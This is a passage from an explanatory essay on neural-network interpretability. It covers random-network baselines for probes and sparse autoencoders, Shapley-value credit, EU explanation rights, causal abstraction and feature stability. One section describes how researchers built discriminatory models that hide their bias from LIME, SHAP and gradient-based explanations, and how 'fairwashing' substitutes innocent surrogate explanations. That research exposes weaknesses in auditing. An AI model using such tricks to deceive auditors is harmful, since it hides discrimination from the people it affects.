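People could easily miss such failures by eye. Two other methods multiply a gradient by the input itself, so their maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation. By then, the correlation between the original and new maps was close to zero when positive and negative values were distinguished.

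One weakness of the test is that a method can fail it on one set of images and pass it on another, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different from those for the trained one. Guided backpropagation's failure in the first study still counts against using it on similar images.

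*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the test to language models. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, even though the randomised network had learned nothing about sentiment.

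This happens because the analysis involves many tests. At the 5% level, 200 tests where no real effect exists will give about ten false positives. A multiple-comparison correction makes each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 200 would need a p-value below 0.00025. The correlations in the random BERT are individually weak and, according to the paper, unlikely to survive a correction.

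In harder cases, a result is far better than guessing but no better than one from a random network. The experimenters trained probes to detect positive reviews from BERT's activations, this time with 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 randomised copies. They then calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 100 random networks, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match or beat the trained network. Probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer reached p < 0.05. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did.

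Probes do well on random networks partly because information about the words survives random layers. A probe can learn which activations go with which words without the network having computed anything useful. One experiment measured how much of this information was there from the start, using probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Scores were given as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. Probes on the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already scored about 0.45, and probes scored about 0.38 after random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers gave clearly better scores than the random ones, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

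Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. A language model described what activates each direction, and they scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise the words that activate that direction. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. A control in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

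The directions did differ. In the random networks they tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues also allow that descriptions of a random network may be true, because even random layers pass on information about the words they receive. "Active on the word *river*" could correctly describe one direction. Their experiment therefore shows that a high score is poor evidence of a learned calculation, not that the descriptions are false.

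Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed part of it at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of making targeted changes to a model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and many rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Because the correct directions were known, this is more direct evidence than the random baselines that an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

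### Degrees and levels of truth

Strict faithfulness may be too much to ask. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which makes it wrong for some inputs. Critics can then refute any method by finding one of those inputs. This argument doesn't always hold, since the formula based on distance is exact for every input even though it omits h1 and h2. But Jacovi and Goldberg are probably right that exact explanations will be rare for large networks. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space.

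Camburu found that a single prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its input features. The damaged network, with the bias of h2 at −1.5, shows how this can happen. It computes "or", so its output of 1 at (1, 1) has two equally true explanations: x1 is on, which guarantees the output whatever x2 is, and x2 is on, which guarantees it whatever x1 is.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make a similar point about levels of detail. Biologists may treat a neuron's firing as one simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description captures the only real mechanism. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and recommend judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

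Explanations at different levels can still be judged true or false, because each can state the level it describes. "The output depends only on the sum of the inputs" describes the exclusive-or network's overall behaviour, and "h2 cancels h1 at (1, 1)" describes its components. Both are true, but "it looks up the answer in a list" is false. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler causal model matches a detailed one, makes such comparisons between levels precise.

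A claim can also include an error tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues' framework requires that a person could reconstruct each explained component from the explanation to within a tolerance ε. Suppose the weight on h2 is −1.7 instead of −2. The explanation "the output is h1 minus twice h2" is then wrong by 0.3 at (1, 1) and exact at the other corners. It passes if ε is 0.5 and fails if ε is 0.1. People choose the tolerance to suit their purpose, but after that, whether the explanation passes depends only on the network.

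## Interpretability as fairness

Many people want interpretability so that an applicant can contest a decision or an auditor can find discrimination. An explanation can be true and easy to follow and still not help someone who suspects that a bank refused them because of their race. Researchers also use "fair" in a different sense, to describe an explanation that divides the credit for an output justly among the inputs. Fair credit can hinder fair treatment, because a just division sometimes gives zero credit to an input that decided someone's application.

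### Explanations for people who want to object

A lender can't make a network fair just by leaving race out of its inputs. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that postcodes and surnames can indicate race, so a network may discriminate through them.

Auditors can detect some discrimination from outputs alone. A common test is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get the favourable decision. If a lender approves 40% of one group and 60% of the other, the ratio is about 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.8. This shows that the groups fare differently, but not why. Du and colleagues suggest using explanations to find the reason. If surname and postcode contribute most to a loan decision, they would conclude that the model discriminates by race. That seems too quick, since a postcode also carries information about house prices, for example,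 but the auditor can then change those features and see whether the outputs change. In one study that they review, systems that rate emotion in text gave sentences with common African American first names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness than sentences with common European American ones.

An image may have no single input to check for bias. Researchers can instead look for a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept such as gender, and measure how the output changes as the activations move along it. Du and colleagues describe an image classifier that had learned a direction for gender. It became much more confident that a picture showed a doctor as the activations moved away from "woman".

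Unfairness can sometimes be found without explanations. Three commercial-style tests of gender recognition from faces found it by counting errors, with error rates of up to 34.7% for women with darker skin and at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The case for explanations is therefore strongest for individuals. An auditor with thousands of decisions can calculate rates for each group, but someone refused a loan has only one decision, and an explanation may be the only evidence they can get. It may also reveal that the lender had the wrong data about them, which no group statistic would show.

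### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It had concluded that she wasn't creditworthy, based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to an Austrian court, the information she received also showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the profile behind the refusal. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law entitled her to know, and the Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

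The judges held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

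The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a question about sensitivity. They left the Austrian court to decide whether that would be enough in this case.

Checking whether an explanation is true is harder. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to hand over its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, which would have let the customer compare her score with other people's. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt these demands. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access as a rule, but a person may still have to rely on someone else to check the explanation.

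The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (current text from the AI Act Service Desk), people can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, but applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by machine, so Article 86 probably matters most when a person makes the decision using a system's output.

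It is not entirely clear whether this right applies yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 sets no later date. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems, including the rules that classify them, to 2 December 2027. The right seems to be in force already, although a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 mostly stay outside the Act until someone significantly changes their design.

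### Dividing the credit for an output

Fair credit comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should share it. Let N be the set of n players, and let v(S) be what a group S earns without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. Suppose the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival changes the total. The Shapley value is what a player receives on average. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

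Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole amount there is to divide.
- *Symmetry*: two players who would add the same amount to every group without them get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if we combine two games by adding their values, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

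SHAP, a popular explanation method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats a model's input features as the players in a cooperative game. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes v(S), the value of a set S of features, as the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. In the simplest version, the others take fixed baseline values. Researchers also calculate Shapley values for components inside a network.

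Take the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. If x1 arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and if it arrives second, it lowers it from 1 to 0. So

φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (0 − 1) = 0,

and φ₂ is 0 for the same reason. Efficiency also holds, because the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0) are equal and there is nothing to divide. Yet changing either input to 0 flips the output from 0 to 1.

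Both results are correct. A Shapley value is an input's share of the difference between this output and the baseline output, while sensitivity is how the output would change if one input changed from its current value. The output here is the sum of two parts, h1 and −2·h2. By additivity, each input's Shapley value is the sum of its credits for the two parts, 1 and −1, which cancel. An input that the network ignored completely would also get 0, as the null player axiom requires, so you can't tell the two cases apart from the final credits alone.

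The credits also depend on the baseline:

| Baseline for the output at (1, 1) | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average over the four corners | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

All four rows satisfy the axioms, which determine how to divide the credit once someone has chosen v, but not which v to choose. A company could make an input look unimportant by its choice of baseline, without making any arithmetic error.

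### Fair credit for an unfair decision

Suppose a lender uses this network. The lender sets x1 to 1 if the applicant belongs to a protected group and x2 to 1 if they live in a certain district, and approves the loan when the output is 1. An applicant from the group who lives in the district has the input (1, 1), so the lender refuses them. With (0, 0) as the baseline, group membership gets an attribution of zero for the refusal. But the lender would have approved the same applicant if they hadn't belonged to the group.

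Demographic parity wouldn't reveal this either if all four kinds of applicant are equally common, because the lender approves half of the group and half of everyone else. The explanation the EU judges suggested would reveal it, because changing x1 changes the result. Knowing this is probably more useful to someone who wants to contest a decision.

Discrimination through a proxy raises a different problem, because the credit given to group membership depends on how v is calculated. A model might output x2, a person's district, and ignore x1, their group membership, in a city so segregated that the two are always equal and each is 1 for half the people. Günther and colleagues describe two common ways to calculate v. The *interventional* version varies the missing features independently of the known ones. For someone with both inputs at 1, it gives x1 a credit of 0 and x2 a credit of 0.5. The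 *observational* version fills in the missing features with values that usually go with the known ones. Knowing x1 is then enough to predict the output, so each input gets 0.25.

The interventional answer describes the model's calculation, which never uses x1. The observational answer shows that the decisions follow group lines, which an auditor may care about more, but someone could easily mistake it for evidence that the model uses group membership directly. Each division is fair by its own v, so the axioms don't determine which one to use. That depends on whether the auditor wants to know about the model's calculation or its effect on the group.

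### Innocent explanations of discriminatory models

Explanations can protect people only if they work when a company has something to hide. Around 2020, several research groups deliberately built discriminatory models and tried to make the explanations look harmless.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how a model can hide discrimination from two popular explanation methods. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for many altered versions of the input, and SHAP also needs outputs for altered inputs. Many of these inputs are unrealistic, such as a very young defendant with a very long criminal record. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise them, and used it to build a model that applied a discriminatory rule to inputs that looked real and a harmless rule to those that looked altered. In a test on data about criminal defendants,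 the discriminatory rule used only race, and the harmless rule used made-up features unrelated to race. LIME reported the made-up features as the most important, although race decided the outcome for real defendants. The trick worked less completely against SHAP.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) trained an existing network further, penalizing it for responding to small changes in a sensitive feature. Several explanation methods then ranked the feature as less important, although the network could still discriminate and its accuracy hardly changed.

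A small function shows how this is possible. Let s(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2), where x is 0 or 1 depending on someone's gender. The function is flat near 0 and near 1, so its slope is zero for every person. But s(0) is 0 and s(1) is 1, because the function rises between those two values, where x never falls. An explanation based on slopes would therefore give gender no importance, although gender entirely determines the output.

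A third approach, which Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) called *fairwashing*, leaves the discriminatory model unchanged and replaces the explanation. They searched many short lists of if-then rules for ones that closely matched a model's decisions but treated the groups more equally than the model did. A company could publish such a list as an explanation of its model.

A surrogate can agree closely with a model and still pass a fairness test that the model fails. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 applicants in one group and 200 of 500 in another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.67, which fails the usual test of demographic parity because it is below 0.8. A surrogate that makes the same decisions, except that it approves 40 more people in the second group, agrees with the model on 960 of the 1,000 decisions. Its ratio is 240/300 = 0.8, so it passes. Someone who checked only that the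 surrogate was 96% accurate would wrongly conclude that the model passes too.

These experiments prove that a discriminatory model can come with an innocent explanation, but they don't show how often companies use such explanations. All three tricks would be fairly easy to catch with the right data. Slack and colleagues' model applied its racist rule to real people, so comparing outcomes across races would expose both it and a fairwashed model. Switching gender from 0 to 1 would expose s(x). But the person who gets the explanation usually can't run these checks, and the Austrian customer's experience suggests that misleading information doesn't require an elaborate trick.

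### How much one explanation can reveal

Later work mostly makes the problem look harder. Günther and colleagues report that other researchers have built models whose explanations always look harmless, and that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) found it hard to audit explanations after the fact. Günther and colleagues also ask how much an honest explanation of one decision can reveal about a complicated model.

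Suppose an applicant knows only that the lender's function belongs to some large class, such as all differentiable functions. Learning their own result rules out every function that would have given them a different one. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one more function. They call it *informative* only if the remaining functions are less complex as a set, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well functions from the set can fit random labels.

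By this standard, slopes and counterfactual explanations are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. The function s(x) partly shows why, since we can infer almost nothing about its value elsewhere from its slope at one point. The explanations become informative under further assumptions, such as that the function's slopes are small and change slowly, or that the decision tree has few levels. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds for all inputs near the applicant's own.

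Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods of this kind could satisfy Article 86, but their theorems don't quite support this. Someone contesting a loan refusal doesn't need to know the whole function. The lender's admission that it would have approved them had they belonged to another group may be enough for their case, even if it leaves the set of possible functions as complex as before. Article 86 also requires an explanation only of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The theorems are a much bigger problem for auditors who hope to learn how a model treats everyone by collecting explanations of individual decisions.

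### A meaning of interpretability or a purpose?

One answer is that fairness is only a reason for wanting interpretability. Lipton listed checking for discrimination among researchers' motives. A lender that follows the rule "refuse everyone with x1 = 1" plainly discriminates, even though the rule is easy to understand and accurately describes how the lender decides. Another lender might treat everyone fairly using a network that nobody understands. On this view, an explanation only has to be true and understandable, and whether people use it to stop discrimination is a separate matter.

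The other answer is that fairness sets a standard for the explanation itself. The explanation "h2 cancels h1 when both inputs are on" is true of the lender's network at (1, 1), and an engineer can understand it. But the refused applicant can't use it to contest the decision, because it doesn't mention the group or the district. Someone who judges explanations by whether they help people contest decisions would reject this one, although it meets the other two standards. The EU judges took a similar position when they tied the content of an explanation to the right to contest a decision.

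The first answer is right about networks, since making a network easier to interpret doesn't make it fairer. But the second is right that the purpose determines which true explanations are useful. Fair credit is a weaker candidate for what interpretability means. It is a property of the explanation, but inputs have no interests, so giving x1 too little credit doesn't wrong it. The axioms are better understood as accounting rules. Efficiency, for example, requires an explanation to assign the whole difference.

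An explanation for a refused applicant has to be about things the law protects or the applicant could dispute, such as group membership, address or income. A network's inputs and neurons may not correspond to any of these. In that case, someone has to decide which pixels, words or activations to group together before they can ask whether a decision depended on race.

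## Interpretability as a choice of partition

Before anyone can describe what a part of a network does, they have to decide what the parts are. On the last of the four views, interpreting a network means dividing its inputs, their features or its internals into parts that people can name, and the rest of the explanation is fairly easy once the division is good.

### Why the parts come first

We can say that "h2 cancels h1 when both inputs are on" only if we treat h1 and h2 as the parts. If we treat the whole hidden layer as one part, we can say only that it leads to the right answer. If we treat each of the nine parameters as a part, we have nine numbers that we have no names for.

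Gauderis and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three stages: decomposing the network, describing each part, and testing the descriptions. They argue that a bad decomposition undermines the other two stages, because the descriptions can all be correct and still not explain the whole network. Someone who sawed a clock into one-centimetre cubes could list the contents of each cube accurately and still not know how the clock keeps time. Dividing it into a spring, gears and hands would already give them most of the explanation.

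This is a strong argument that some partitions are much better than others. It doesn't show how to find a good one, or that there is only one.

### Dividing the inputs

A network of ReLU neurons divides its own inputs. Each neuron is either on, when it passes its sum through, or off, when it gives zero. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so its output is a linear function of the input. The inputs that share a pattern of on and off neurons form a *linear region*. The exclusive-or network has three of these, where s is the sum of the inputs:

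| Region | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | on | off | s |
| s > 1 | on | on | 2 − s |

The three formulas are exact, and the weights fix the boundaries. But a larger network can have far too many regions for anyone to read. A network with 256 hidden neurons has 2²⁵⁶ conceivable patterns. Most never occur, but those that do may still outnumber the training examples.

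In *TreeView*, Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016) made a coarser division for a network of that size, which sorted small patches of outdoor photographs into seven classes, such as grass, sky and cement. They first grouped hidden neurons with similar patterns of activation. Then, for each group of neurons, they clustered the patches by that group's activations, which gave each patch a short list of cluster labels. A decision tree given only these labels classified 94% of patches correctly, compared with 96% for the network.

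The result reads like a process of elimination. For one patch, the first group of neurons ruled out grass, path, sky and window, and it took three more groups to rule out cement. For a patch of window that the network misclassified, the groups failed to separate window from foliage. This explanation is much easier to follow than a list of linear regions, but the analyst chooses how many groups and clusters to make, and different numbers could produce a different one.

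### Grouping features that act together

Another option is to divide the features rather than the inputs. SHAP gives every feature its own credit, which can mislead when features act jointly. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicted many bicycle rentals on a particular day. SHAP counted winter and the humidity in favour of rentals and the moderate temperature against them, which seems backwards. Crediting every combination of the ten features avoids this problem, but it produced 751 non-zero numbers.

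Xu and colleagues' method, iSHAP, puts each feature in exactly one group. Its explanation for the same day had two main groups: the day was dry and warm for winter, and it was a Saturday with little wind. To choose the groups, the method looks for the partition that minimises

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ · Σ |S|(|S| − 1)/2,

where f(x) is the prediction, v(S) is the value of group S on its own, as in the Shapley formula, and both sums run over the groups. The method first shifts the values so that v(∅) is 0. The first term is large if the groups' separate values don't add up to the prediction. One group containing every feature would always make it zero, but would explain nothing. The second term therefore charges λ for every pair of features that share a group.

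For the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, each input alone has a value of 1, and together they have a value of 0. If we keep them apart, the error is (0 − 2)² = 4 and the penalty is 0. If we group them, the error is 0 and the penalty is λ. The method groups them when λ is below 4. At (1, 0), the values of x1 and x2 alone are 1 and 0, which already add up to the output, so the method keeps them apart. The best partition can change from one input to the next and also depends on λ, which a person has to set.

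Ten features have 115,975 possible partitions, and the number grows faster than exponentially. To avoid checking them all, Xu and colleagues test each pair of features for an interaction (a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects) and consider only groups whose members are linked by a chain of interacting pairs. They admit that the test can miss a pair, because it averages over many settings of the other features and a positive interaction in some settings can cancel a negative one in others.

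### Matching neurons to concepts

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to try first. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how well single units of image classifiers match concepts that people have words for.

First, they assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. Second, they ran every image through the network and recorded where in the image each unit was active. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the positions above it. Third, they compared the marked area with the labelled area for each concept:

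IoU = (area in both) / (area in either).

IoU stands for intersection over union, and the areas are totals over all the relevant images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Even a well-placed unit can have a low IoU, because each unit marks only a small area. If a concept covered 5% of the images and a unit marked 0.5%, all in the right place, the IoU would be only 0.1. Bau and colleagues measure the interpretability of a layer by counting the different concepts that have a detector in it.

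We can do the same for the exclusive-or network by treating the four corners as the positions and any activation above zero as active. Neuron h2 is active only at (1, 1), so its IoU with "both inputs are on" is 1/1. Neuron h1 is active at three corners, so its IoU is 1/3 with "both inputs are on" but 3/3 with "at least one input is on", and the layer therefore detects two concepts.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people the image patches that most activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. Some disagreements were about wording, as when the method labelled a unit "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines". The score also depends on the list of concepts, so a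 unit that perfectly detects something missing from the list will score badly.

### The same function with fewer named parts

Bau and colleagues then asked whether single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had suggested that the two are equally interpretable. If so, almost any direction in activation space would match some concept, and the units' labels would reveal little about how the network divides its work.

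They tested this by rotating the activations of the 256 units, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation first, so the network's outputs stay the same. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was smaller.

In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked whether a network could also learn from rotated activations. When they retrained the last layers of AlexNet, accuracy was 51.9% with ordinary activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the later layers evidently don't need parts that people can name. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, also greatly reduced the number of detectors while leaving accuracy about the same.

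In these experiments, units match the listed concepts much better than random directions do. A carefully chosen direction might match them better still, so units aren't necessarily the best parts.

The exclusive-or network shows what changes and what doesn't. Rotating (h1, h2) by 45 degrees gives two new parts:

r1 = (h1 − h2)/√2  
r2 = (h1 + h2)/√2  
y = (3·r1 − r2)/√2

| Input | h1 | h2 | r1 | r2 | y |
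|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0 |

The output is unchanged for every input. But r1 and r2 are now both active whenever at least one input is on, so the number of detected concepts falls from two to one, and no part represents "both inputs are on".

The effects of removing a part change too. At (1, 0), where the output is 1:

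| Part set to zero | Output becomes | Output falls by |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 |
| r1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| r2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

At this input, one neuron accounts for the whole effect and the other for none of it, but if we divide the layer into the rotated directions instead, both parts contribute, with opposite effects. All four measurements are correct, so whether two parts of this layer oppose each other at (1, 0) depends on how we divide the layer.

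Larger components raise the same question. Neurons, attention heads and layers are convenient parts because engineers built them, but a trained network need not use them as separate steps in its computation. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a calculation spread over several layers can often be flattened into fewer, and that researchers have found circuits that run across layers.

### Matching parts to an algorithm

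Concept labels describe what each part responds to, but not how the parts work together. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a network carries out a particular algorithm. It sorts the neurons into groups, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for neurons that the algorithm leaves out. Each variable's group has a rule that turns the group's activations into a value of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change to its group of neurons.

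The partition is essential to the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm could agree under corresponding interventions without anyone knowing where in the network each variable is.

Researchers usually test such a claim with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input but replace the activations of one group with the values they take on a second input. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these tests in which the outputs agree.

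Here are two algorithms for exclusive or:

- **Count and correct.** Count the inputs that are on. If both are on, subtract 2.
- **Or minus and.** Write 1 if at least one input is on and 0 otherwise. If both are on, subtract 1.

Suppose h2 stands for "both are on" in either algorithm, and h1 stands for the count in the first and "at least one is on" in the second. If we run the network on (1, 1) but set h2 to 0, its value on (1, 0), the output is 2. The first algorithm also gives 2, because the count is 2 and nothing is subtracted, but the second gives 1. When we exchange h2 in this way for all 16 pairs of corners, the first algorithm matches the network in all 16 cases and the second in 10. So the network seems to count the inputs that are on and subtract a correction when both are.

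We can also divide the hidden layer into p = h1 − h2 and q = h2. At the corners, p is 1 whenever at least one input is on, and the output is p − q. Exchanging q while holding p fixed gives the outputs that the second algorithm predicts in all 16 cases. Both algorithms are therefore correct abstractions of the same network, under different partitions. They don't contradict each other, because exchanging h2 while holding h1 fixed is a different experiment from exchanging it while holding h1 − h2 fixed.

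This kind of ambiguity is common. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Méloux and colleagues had already shown that many algorithms can match the same network.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Researchers allow parts such as h1 − h2 because networks often seem to spread a variable over many neurons. They apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and then divide the coordinates into groups. In distributed alignment search, they train the map to make the interchange interventions succeed. Most studies use only linear maps, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

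Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task, because some alignment map matches the two perfectly. Their main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.

The theorem holds because, when each input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can use them to identify the input, carry out the algorithm, and move the activations to a point where the network gives the algorithm's answer. The theorem doesn't cover the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, which has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map could find a variable there that records which input is on.

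The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm whose only variable recorded the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights.

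A powerful map can also hide real differences. In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The accuracy of linear maps was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested that the variables were harder to reach there. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so they gave no such evidence about location.

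Two findings make this problem less serious. The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. They had apparently learned facts about particular names, so testing on new material catches at least some empty matches. And for the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which one would hope to see if the maps were measuring something real. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally.

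*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can match a spurious feature by using a neuron that plays no causal role in the model. For example, we can add a neuron h3 = ReLU(x1) to the exclusive-or network and give it an output weight of zero. The output still doesn't depend on which input is on. If we then run the network on (0, 1), but replace the value along the direction (h1 + h3)/√2 with its value on (1, 0), the difference in h3 also changes h1, and both h1 and the output rise from 1 to 1.5. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network uses information about which input is on.

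Whether it is reasonable to allow only linear maps depends on how networks store information, and researchers disagree about the evidence. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encoding. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, and the clearest examples of non-linear storage it discusses come from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Starting with linear maps therefore seems sensible for language models, as long as failing to find a variable isn't taken as proof that it is absent.

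### Do sparse autoencoders find the same parts twice?

Researchers can also let an algorithm choose the parts. Single neurons in language models often respond to unrelated things, so many researchers instead use the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns as the parts. If a network had one true set of parts and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same directions.

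Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each direction learned by one autoencoder with a partner in the other, and called it shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. For a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of about 33,000 directions were shared, compared with 30% of a much larger set from Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the directions in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

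Many of the unshared directions were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and had no close match in the second list. Each run evidently misses some directions that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an inventory of the features the model actually uses.

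Other results are more encouraging, though the percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most directions reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable directions mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones to allow for their lower activity. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings.

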